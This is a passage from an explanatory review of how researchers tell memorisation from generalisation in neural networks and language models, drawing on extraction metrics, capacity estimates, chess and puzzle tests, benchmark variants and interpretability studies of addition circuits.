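P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with exactly s, and P(s) is the average probability of s after 5,000 random beginnings from the training text. The first test is a form of extraction. The second checks whether p makes s much more likely than other beginnings do. In the researchers' example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder, even if the whole sentence is in its training data.

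Predictable text inflates extraction counts because it easily passes the first test. For continuations of 50 tokens, the researchers set m at 0.0001, which a model exceeds if it gives each correct token a probability of about 83%. For names of four tokens, they set it at 0.01, which requires only 32% per token, and a model can easily reach that for a well-known politician or country. They set n separately for each model, using continuations known to be easy to predict.

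Between 55% and 90% of the passages that the largest OPT and Llama models could reproduce failed the second test, depending on the kind of text, with the highest failure rate for names. About 40% failed even among passages that occurred only once in the training data. Larger models had more passages that passed both tests, but these were a smaller share of all the passages they could reproduce.

The researchers compared their ratio with counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages, using models small enough to retrain, and found a correlation of 0.71. This supports using the ratio to rank passages by how much a model depends on having seen them. The ratio is much less suitable for deciding whether a model calculates an answer or remembers it. Suppose "226 + 68 = 294" is in the training text, and a model that has learned column addition gives 294 a probability of 98% after "226 + 68 =". After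 random beginnings, 294 might have an average probability of one in a million. The ratio would be 980,000, so the sum would count as memorised even though the model worked it out. The second test removes continuations that are common everywhere, but not those that follow from their beginnings by a rule.

Another method is to change the prompt slightly and measure how far performance falls. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) applied this to eight models that write or analyse code. StarCoder's performance fell by up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was part of its training data, while QwenCoder's falls stayed below 0.4 on most tests. The models were much less sensitive on Defects4J, a set of software bugs that many researchers suspect of being in training data. This suggests, though far from conclusively, that they had not simply memorised the corrections.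 The paper acknowledges that a model may also be sensitive because it lacks the knowledge to solve the altered problem, and we would expect a model that relies on narrow heuristics to be sensitive too.

| Measure | What testers compare | What it can wrongly count as memorised | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model's continuation and the training passage | Common phrases and simple patterns | Facts stored in different words |
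| Counterfactual memorisation | Models trained with and without the example | Little, if there are enough training runs | Facts that many documents repeat |
| Prior-aware measure | The same continuation after its own beginning and after others | Answers that the model calculates | Stored passages with common endings |
| Sensitivity to changes | Performance on original and altered prompts | Narrow heuristics and gaps in knowledge | Passages the model recognises despite the changes |

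### How many bits a network can hold

Another approach is to measure the total information a network can store. In *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues did this by training language models on random strings. No rule helps to predict the tokens in a random string, so a model can do better than guessing only by storing the strings.

Suppose there are 2,048 possible tokens. Identifying one takes 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has stored 9 bits about that token. Adding this up over every token in the training strings gives the total stored. The total rises as the training set grows, until the model is full, and the highest total serves as the estimate of the model's capacity. For models with the GPT architecture, this was about 3.6 bits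 per parameter.

This figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels in another family of transformers and got 0.78 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. These figures measure what the networks actually stored, so better training might raise them.

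At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. Divided over the 1.4 trillion tokens on which Chinchilla trained, this is

(70 billion × 3.6) / 1.4 trillion = 0.18 bits per token.

Storing the training text word for word would take far more capacity than Chinchilla has. Hoffmann's formula gives the model a loss of 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token. This is the information still needed to identify each token given the model's predictions, and over the whole training text it comes to about 16 times the model's capacity. The smaller Olmo 3 model has a capacity of only 0.004 bits per training token. Neither model can be a copy of its training text, and the lower estimates of capacity make the shortfall larger.

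By this calculation, the network could still memorise many selected items. If a 50-token passage takes 140 bits, at 2.8 bits per token, then 252 billion bits could hold 1.8 billion passages. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of about 11 bits each and would fit in roughly 3 million parameters, less than 0.005% of the network. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 20-bit answers would take less than a millionth of the capacity. So a model's size doesn't show whether it stored the answers to a particular test, and it doesn't rule out a very large collection of heuristics.

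Capacity is, however, a reason to expect more memorisation after a cut in data. With a tenth of the text, the same network would have 1.8 bits of capacity per token, enough to store a large part of what it could not predict. Morris's team report that, as the training set grows, models memorise until they reach capacity, then store less about particular training examples and begin to generalise. These results compare models trained on different amounts of data, not stages of a single run, so they do not show grokking. They do agree with Varma's experiments on memorising circuits in suggesting that a model trained on less data relies more on memory.

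Language models probably use much less than their full memorisation capacity when they are trained on most of their text only once. According to Gan and colleagues, one study found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and that repeated passes over the facts bring the model closer to a limit.

### Networks trained on random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors showed that image classifiers can learn random labels. If an experimenter assigns the labels in a training set at random, so that a photograph of a frog may be labelled a ship, an ordinary network can still learn the assigned label of every training image. A network that can memorise a dataset in this way can also learn something general from the same images when their labels are correct, so its size alone doesn't determine which it will do.

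In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested such networks on new images. They trained 20 networks with different starting parameters on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using the same random labels for each network. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions became more confident but matched less often as training went on, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the correct labels mostly made matching predictions on new images too.

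This rules out one account of memorisation, in which a network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If the networks shared a measure of similarity, they would have given the same labels. The result also supports checking whether separately trained networks agree on new inputs, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues did with image generators. Confidence is a much less useful measure, since these networks were confident about answers that depended on their starting parameters.

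Attri and Guth doubt that the networks store each label independently. A network that did so should need to see an image the same number of times however many others there were. In fact, the number of passes needed to learn 95% of the labels fell as the training set grew. For n images with random labels, it was roughly

34.7 + 75,000/n,

or about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000.

I am less sure that this shows one stored label helping another. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of times the network is shown an image, which is 34.7 × n + 75,000. The 75,000 does not depend on n, and it was nearly the same for correct labels, random labels and images made of random pixels. It might just be the amount of training that a new network needs before it can learn efficiently. The researchers do not settle why the number of passes falls. It also fell when they kept the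 number of updates per pass roughly constant, but doing so involved increasing the learning rate for larger datasets.

### Why good learners also memorise

Memorising can be necessary for doing well on new examples. Feldman argued this, also in 2020, from the observation that many kinds of example are rare. Suppose a fifth of all dog photographs show 2,000 rare breeds, each making up one photograph in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 37% of these breeds will appear exactly once. Those breeds make up about 7% of new photographs, and a network that ignores isolated examples will fail on them. Remembering the single photograph of each breed would let the network recognise similar dogs.

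The network can't distinguish a photograph of a rare breed from one with the wrong label, so it has to memorise both. Memorising the wrong label does little harm if few new photographs resemble the mislabelled one. High counterfactual memorisation of some training examples is therefore compatible with good generalisation, and may even be the reason for it. This argument is strongest for data with many rare kinds of example, and weak for modular addition, where one algorithm covers every case.

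To use language, a model has to learn both rules and exceptions, such as that the past tense of "jump" is "jumped" but the past tense of "go" is "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and takes the sign of the sum. The other labels are random "facts", and the learner isn't told which ones they are. It has to apply the rule to new examples and also recall the random labels.

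With 10% random labels, a single-layer network could not both apply the rule well and recall the random labels well. Weak weight decay let it recall more of those labels but made it worse at the rule. Much larger learners could do both, and some designs recalled nearly all the random labels. In the theory, one part of the larger learner's response to an input follows the rule, and other parts can store exceptions. Perfect recall of arbitrary facts is therefore no evidence that a network lacks a rule. The theory covers networks whose first layer is fixed and extremely wide, which are very different from language models. In an experiment with photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features were better at combining the rule with recall.

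The same model gives a counterexample to the argument from collapse. Farné's team calculate the error of an ideal learner, which infers the rule as well as the examples allow. With about 2.2 examples for each of the d numbers, even this learner gets 20% of new cases wrong. When there are many examples, its error is inversely proportional to their number, so a tenfold cut in data would raise an error of 0.1% to about 1%. Its accuracy falls because fewer examples leave it less certain about the hidden weights, not because it has lost stored answers.

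### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents affect a model's answer to a new question. Zhang's team adapted their formula to measure the influence of a training document x on another text, y:

infl(x → y) = E[M(A(S), y) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), y) | x not in S].

The only change is that the model is now scored on y instead of x. For most new articles, no single training document had much influence. The exceptions were usually close copies of a training document. The largest influence, 0.38, was between two identical articles with slightly different web addresses. A news-agency report had an influence of 0.12 on an almost identical version from another website, and two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey match scored 0.07. High influence can therefore reveal that test material overlaps with the training data.

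Low influence is harder to interpret. A model might predict a sentence from general patterns in thousands of documents, or from a fact that thousands of documents state. In both cases, removing one document would barely change the prediction.

In 2024 Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning questions. They used a trained model's parameters, without retraining, to estimate which pre-training documents most influenced its answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For reasoning questions, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. The same documents tended to influence the answers to several questions that needed the same method.

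This is evidence against a lookup table for those reasoning questions, because a table would depend on documents that contained the answers. However, the estimates are approximate and covered only a sample of the pre-training text, so an answer could have been in a document outside the sample. A model trained on documents that demonstrate a method could also learn either the full method or only heuristics that imitate it on familiar problems.

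## Tests on unfamiliar problems

Tracing an answer back to training documents requires access to those documents, which companies seldom publish. Anyone who can query a model can instead test it on increasingly unfamiliar problems that follow the same rule. A model that relies on a lookup table should fail at once, one that relies on heuristics should gradually get worse, and one that uses a general algorithm should stay equally accurate.

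That last prediction assumes that the model carries out the algorithm without mistakes. Unfamiliar problems are often longer or more intricate, and small errors add up over many steps, as they did in the pruned models' solutions to competition problems. Accuracy can therefore fall even when the model uses a correct method every time. Ideally a tester would change how familiar a problem is without changing the number of steps, but this is hard.

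### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess is a convenient subject because its rules are the same in every position and large databases show which positions players often reach. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares three groups of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second group, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and discarded any position in the database. These positions are new but somewhat resemble ordinary openings. For the third group, the researchers placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

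The researchers described each position in a line of text and asked language models for the best move. The models were three generations from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All of them used the least reasoning their settings allowed. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which lets it write out much more working before answering. The table shows the share of answers that were not legal moves.

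| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Random placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and an end square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's last figure is inflated because 40% of its answers on random placements hit a length limit. Without those answers, the figure is 54%.

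With little reasoning, the models behave much as we would expect if they relied on heuristics. GPT-5 usually found a legal move in the second group, which stored answers can't explain, since those positions were almost certainly new to it. A habit of playing common opening moves could explain many of these successes, because such moves are often still legal after a few random ones. That habit would help far less when the pieces are scattered over the board.

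The quality of the legal moves also fell. The researchers used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate how much each move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns in familiar openings, 292 after random moves and 537 on random placements. Part of this increase comes from the positions, since a careless move loses more on some boards than on others, so the researchers compared each model with a player who picks legal moves at random. GPT-5 lost about a quarter as much as the random player in familiar openings, but on random placements none of the GPT models did better than random without moderate reasoning.

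Even this comparison doesn't fully separate unfamiliar positions from difficult ones. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss rose from 4 centipawns in familiar openings to 54 on random placements. Those placements may be harder for any player, or Leela may also depend partly on familiar patterns.

### The rule about check

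Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves than on the weak ones. They argue that a good move may be harder to find on a strange board, but the rules for a legal move never change, and applying them takes no strategic judgement. They cite an experiment in which people looked for checks on a simplified board. An unfamiliar notation slowed both experts and novices, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

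However, random placement changes how often particular rules matter. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the familiar openings. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random placements occurred in these positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random placements that began in check and about 1% of the others. Its remaining errors therefore mostly involved one rule, which seldom matters in an opening.

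Being in check doesn't explain the whole pattern, because even when the player was not in check, GPT-4o made illegal moves more often on random placements (52%) than after random moves (33%). At most, the experiment shows that these models don't reliably apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar boards when they answer almost immediately.

### What extra reasoning bought

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar openings, 85% after random moves and 65% on random placements. These averages count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. The model used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 on random placements. Pleiss and colleagues divide the improvement by the number of tokens and get a reduction of 22.5% per thousand tokens in familiar openings and 3.8% on random placements. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies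 what a model has memorised.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a loss can't fall by more than 100%. Even perfect play on the random placements would have reduced the loss by only 5.9% per thousand tokens. Any method that needs more steps for harder problems, such as column addition with longer numbers, would look worse on this measure.

The fall in illegal moves is better evidence about what reasoning does. Reasoning cut the rate from 21% to zero after random moves, and from 65% to 12% on random placements, where the model had no stored game to recall. GPT-5 had evidently learned more of the rules than its quick answers showed. Arithmetic gives a similar result. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. From the first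 score alone, a tester might have concluded that the model had memorized a few products and had no general method.

Reasoning also affects how we should interpret progress between model generations. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in familiar openings but by only 6% on random placements. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise little better, but the comparison leaves out GPT-5's longer reasoning, which cut the loss on random placements by 65%.

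### A chess network with known training data

Nobody outside an AI company can be sure which chess positions its models were trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move in more than 500 million positions from ordinary games. Before training, they removed every board where one side had two bishops on the same colour of square, and every board with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. They then tested the network on such boards and on others that could not have been in its training data.

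| Boards | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions, new to the network | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The rules carried over much better than the strategy. The last column probably exaggerates the decline, because Stockfish's first choice means less when many moves are good. The last row is an unusually easy test of legality. A lone king can hardly ever put White in check, so the network mostly needs to know how the pieces move. It still made illegal moves on about a tenth of those boards, so it had learned something close to a general rule but not quite one.

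These results show that a transformer can learn rules that work well beyond the kinds of board it trained on. The architecture therefore does not make the language models' illegal moves inevitable. The models may have had too little chess in their training text, or too little capacity for it alongside more common subjects, as with the rare tasks that Huang and colleagues studied.

People may also depend on familiar positions. The network did about as well from shuffled starting positions as in ordinary chess against people and programs on the website Lichess. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, it dropped from third place out of six to fifth. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling also deprives human opponents of the openings they have memorised, whereas Stockfish searches for a move the same way in both games.

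### Altered word problems

An older way to make problems less familiar is to alter questions from a public test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions each of 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve them. Most of the 25 models tested did better on the original questions than on a typical set of altered ones, and changing numbers hurt performance more than changing names. The researchers suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

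Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. One reason is that 100 original questions are a small sample. A model that can solve 80% of such questions would quite often score anywhere from 75 to 85 on a particular set of 100. The altered questions also contained larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh's team had tried to keep the ranges similar. The larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked calculation.

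In a second experiment, which Długosz's team did not re-examine, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The results are harder to explain by chance or arithmetic. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Their arithmetic was otherwise correct, so the error was in deciding which calculation to do. The heuristic of subtracting leftover numbers works on many school problems, where each number usually has a purpose. All the models did worse with irrelevant details, and one small model's score fell by more than 65%.

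These scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o's score barely changed when only the names and numbers were different, but o1-preview, a stronger model, still did much worse when problems included irrelevant details. *A2RBench* (2026) tests newer models in a similar way, replacing the symbols in abstract puzzles while keeping the rule. On 108 of its original puzzles, GPT-5 solved 38%, while the later GPT-5.4 solved 23% with about a third as many tokens. A newer model doesn't always do better on such tests, especially if it uses fewer tokens.

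Rewording a question can make it harder as well as less familiar. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewrote 100 questions from MMLU so that they described people and things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, which the paper attributes to reliance on familiar wording. But the models also had to work out what each description referred to before they could answer. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its score did not fall, perhaps because the wording suited it. Another of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original questions, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests a fault in the testing more than a lack of knowledge.

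### Puzzles that models both memorised and learned

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which from what they say about each other. If Anna says that Ben is a knave, then exactly one of them is a knight. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used a program to generate these puzzles with two to eight people. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles of the kind they used, so a model could have stored answers to only a tiny fraction of them.

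They trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. They then altered one statement, or part of one, in each training puzzle so that the answer changed. Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not consistently after the change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles it still solves when altered).

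If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those 90 when they are altered, its score is 0.5. Measured scores on the eight-person puzzles reached about this level.

The same training also improved the models' performance on new puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in training. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. As Llama trained for longer, it memorised more puzzles, but it also became more likely to solve the altered version of a puzzle it had got right. A model with a high memorisation score can therefore still have learned something general.

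The models' learning was still limited. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero. The swap doesn't make the logic any harder, so the models had probably tied their method to the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave". People might also slip here, but a drop this large would be surprising in someone who had understood the puzzle.

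The best of the models that Xie and colleagues tested without extra training solved 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, a newer model that reasons at length, solved 86% of puzzles with eight people and 67% with 18. If o1 used a correct procedure with the same small chance of a mistake for each person, then based on its eight-person score it would solve about 71% of 18-person puzzles, close to the actual 67%. This check is rough, since the number of steps may grow faster than the number of people, but it shows that a model's score can fall for reasons other than a lack of familiar examples.

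### Games without instructions

Chess, school mathematics and logic puzzles are common in training text, so a model may know the rules before the test begins. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead uses simple computer games without instructions. According to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), players have to find out how a game works and what its goal is. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version with six games, each with eight to ten levels and something new to discover on every level.

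*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a system that finishes every level but takes many unnecessary actions would score less than 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which set out the plans for the test, presents this scoring as a way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn.

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model. Pleiss and colleagues cite the scores below 1% as evidence of persistent limits on generalisation. Those scores are evidence about the models of early 2026, but they no longer support a claim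 about language models in general.

The 62.7% score is for the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game state to the model and sends back its actions. On the same day, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Much of its shortfall on the standard harness therefore came from a lack of help with keeping track of the game. Harnesses can also be designed around particular games, and *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* notes that some recent ones do very well on the public set.

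The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so stored solutions can't explain the gain unless the games have leaked. The actual cause is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may be much better at exploring and testing ideas in any new setting. Its developers may also have trained it on thousands of similar games, which could have taught it heuristics such as trying each control in turn or looking for a matching shape. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that such targeted training weakened the earlier ARC tests despite their careful design. Either explanation could account for a high score on unseen games, and both would involve generalisation, but the heuristics would help mainly with similar games, while better exploration would help in a much wider range of settings.

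Whether a game is unfamiliar to a model depends on the model's training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed for GPT-6 Astra. A game that is unfamiliar to one model could also be familiar to its successor a few months later. Researchers can be more certain about what is new to talkie, because its training text dates from before 1931. To test GPT-6 Astra, they would need games that differ from its training games in known ways, and would then measure how quickly its score falls as the differences grow.

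## Algorithms and heuristics found inside language models

Researchers need access to a model's weights to trace how it computes an answer, but they do not need to know which problems are new to it. Those outside the AI companies therefore study open models, usually with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They have found a general copying procedure in these models, but their explanations of how the models do arithmetic seem at first to contradict each other.

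### Copying in two steps

Induction heads are a clear example of a general algorithm in a language model. If a story mentions a dog called Teapot Wednesday and a later sentence begins with "Teapot", an induction head makes "Wednesday" a likely next word.

The circuit uses two attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

1. A head in an early layer copies to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Wednesday" now also carries the information that "Teapot" came before it.
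2. At the second "Teapot", a head in a later layer finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one. It copies the token at that position, "Wednesday", towards the output, which raises its probability.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls the two operations prefix matching and copying. A single-layer network can't carry out this procedure, however much text it trains on, because the second head needs the output of the first.

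A table of all ordered pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 2.5 billion entries, whereas the two heads apply the same steps to every pair. But copying gives the right continuation only when the text repeats itself, and the procedure doesn't determine what to predict if different words followed "Teapot" at different points in the text.

According to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), induction heads emerge in large transformers at about the same time as a sudden change in the loss.

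### How researchers test an explanation

Researchers rely mainly on three tests to show that a model uses a particular procedure. Nikankin and colleagues used all three to study arithmetic.

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to read information from a network's internal activity. Nikankin's team tried to read the answers to arithmetic problems at each layer of Llama 3 8B. They succeeded reliably only at the last position in the prompt, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the model has computed the answer by about halfway through its layers. However, a classifier can also find information that the model never uses, which might include, for example, the number of letters in a name.

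Ablation means switching a component off, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average output over many prompts. If the model then fails, the component was contributing something, but success is harder to interpret because other components may have compensated.

In activation patching, researchers swap internal activity between two prompts. Nikankin's team ran a model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with its output for "21 + 17 =". If this makes 38 more probable and 158 less probable, the component carries information that affects the answer. Huang and colleagues used a similar intervention inside an OLMo model. They moved one token to another's position, and the answer changed accordingly.

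Researchers can then test a whole proposed circuit by leaving it alone and replacing everything else with averages. Nikankin's team measured the score of the correct answer as a share of the highest score that the model gave to any answer. They calculated the circuit's faithfulness as

(S_circuit − S_none) / (S_model − S_none),

where the three scores come from the circuit alone, from a model with every component averaged, and from the intact model. The result was 0.96, so the circuit explained nearly all of this measure. But the team used only problems that the model had answered correctly. The 96% therefore doesn't cover the model's mistakes, which might reveal more about the limits of its method.

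### One sum, three accounts

The sum 36 + 59 = 95 is small enough to be within the range of all the main studies of addition in language models.

For this sum, the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin's team describe might include one unit that boosts answers from 80 to 99, another that boosts answers from 90 to 120, and a third that boosts answers ending in 5. All three units boost 95, while only two boost each of 85, 94 and 105.

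The circuit needed only about 200 units in each of 16 later layers, or 1.5% of the units in those layers. The researchers matched 91% of these units to rules that people can recognise, counting a match when the cases that a unit responded to most strongly overlapped enough with the cases the rule covers. When they switched off all the units for one rule at a time, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other problems. Some accuracy remained, partly because other rules also supported the correct answer.

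The researchers found that the problems the model got wrong had more units with matching rules, on average, than the problems it got right. But the units there raised the correct answer's score by slightly less, so the errors seem to come from rules that are too weak or imprecise rather than missing.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the process differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inside these models, each number has a position on a line and on several circles, like the dials in the rotation algorithm for clock arithmetic. The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together they form what the researchers call a generalised helix, and nine quantities specify a number's place on it:

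a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To add two numbers on a circle, the model adds their angles and ignores complete turns.

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What this angle implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
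| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in the rotation algorithm, the circles work better together. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the last circle but on opposite sides of the first. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, but the line distinguishes them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. At the layer where it worked best, replacing GPT-J's representation of a number with the nine-part helix description had 86% of the effect of using the full representation, compared with 37% for a nine-term polynomial. Fitting a helix to the numbers in a random order didn't work, so the result wasn't just due to the formula's flexibility. Removing the helix from the model's activity harmed performance about as much as removing the entire representation of the number.

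In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 mostly convert it into a token. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect this step uses the same trigonometric identities as the rotation algorithm, but their evidence for the other steps doesn't show that it does.

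Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found two parallel paths when the model adds two numbers. One estimates the answer's approximate size, and the other works out its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the first path might narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, which leaves only 95. An independent review of the paper describes one part of the second path, which responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

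This part works like an entry in a lookup table of only about 100 combinations of last digits. The model can use the entry for 6 and 9 on 36 + 59, 86 + 19 and many other sums. People who learn column addition also memorise what 6 and 9 make. A procedure can therefore contain memorised facts and still be much more general than a table of questions and answers.

### How far the accounts conflict

Differences between models explain only some of the disagreement. Nikankin's team studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and versions of Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the same first two models and similar versions of Llama. The two studies used different ranges of numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to the prompt because the models did better with them.

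The two accounts also describe different levels of the same computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark focus on how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin's team focus on what individual units respond to. A unit that responds to the 180° position on the circle for last digits would look like a heuristic for answers ending in 5, and one that responds to part of the circle that repeats every 100 numbers would look like a heuristic for a range of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that the inputs to important units vary regularly with the two numbers and their sum, and Nikankin's team accept that some heuristics may rely on such patterns. The two paths in Claude, one for size and one for the last digit, could also use a line and a circle.

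The remaining disagreement is about how the model builds the answer's helix, a step that nobody has isolated. If the units that build it add angles in the same way for every pair of numbers, the model has a general algorithm, perhaps a noisy one. If instead each unit supplies a correction for a limited set of pairs, the helix is a convenient format for the output of many heuristics. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the sums right and GPT-J got 80.5%, but accuracy doesn't settle the question, because either a noisy algorithm or an imperfect set of heuristics could miss a fifth of the sums, as GPT-J did.

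Neither account supports the claim that these models add by looking up whole sums. But the evidence that they use a procedure is limited to small numbers that each fit in one token. GPT-J represents numbers of 100 or more in a noticeably different way, so a method that works below 100 may not extend to them. Models that split numbers into digits must use additional steps to combine the digits.

How researchers search for explanations can also influence what they find. Nikankin's team matched units to rules they had chosen in advance, and they acknowledge that a method without this human bias might find different rules. Anthropic says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside Claude. The parts of a model that researchers have not described could contain its exact procedure, or exceptions that make its procedure inexact.

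### Separating shared weights from specialised ones

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation throughout a model instead of tracing one task. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when someone changes the weights. Near a minimum, changing the weights by a small amount d in some direction raises the loss by about

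½ × h × d²,

where h is the curvature in that direction. A memorised passage tends to have high curvature, because the model can reproduce it only if certain weights are exactly right.

Averaging over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose that changing the weights in one direction affects all of 1,000 examples, with a curvature of 2 for each, so the average is also 2. Another direction affects only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100, so its average is 0.1. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include many that affect only individual passages, while high average curvature indicates that many inputs depend on the same direction.

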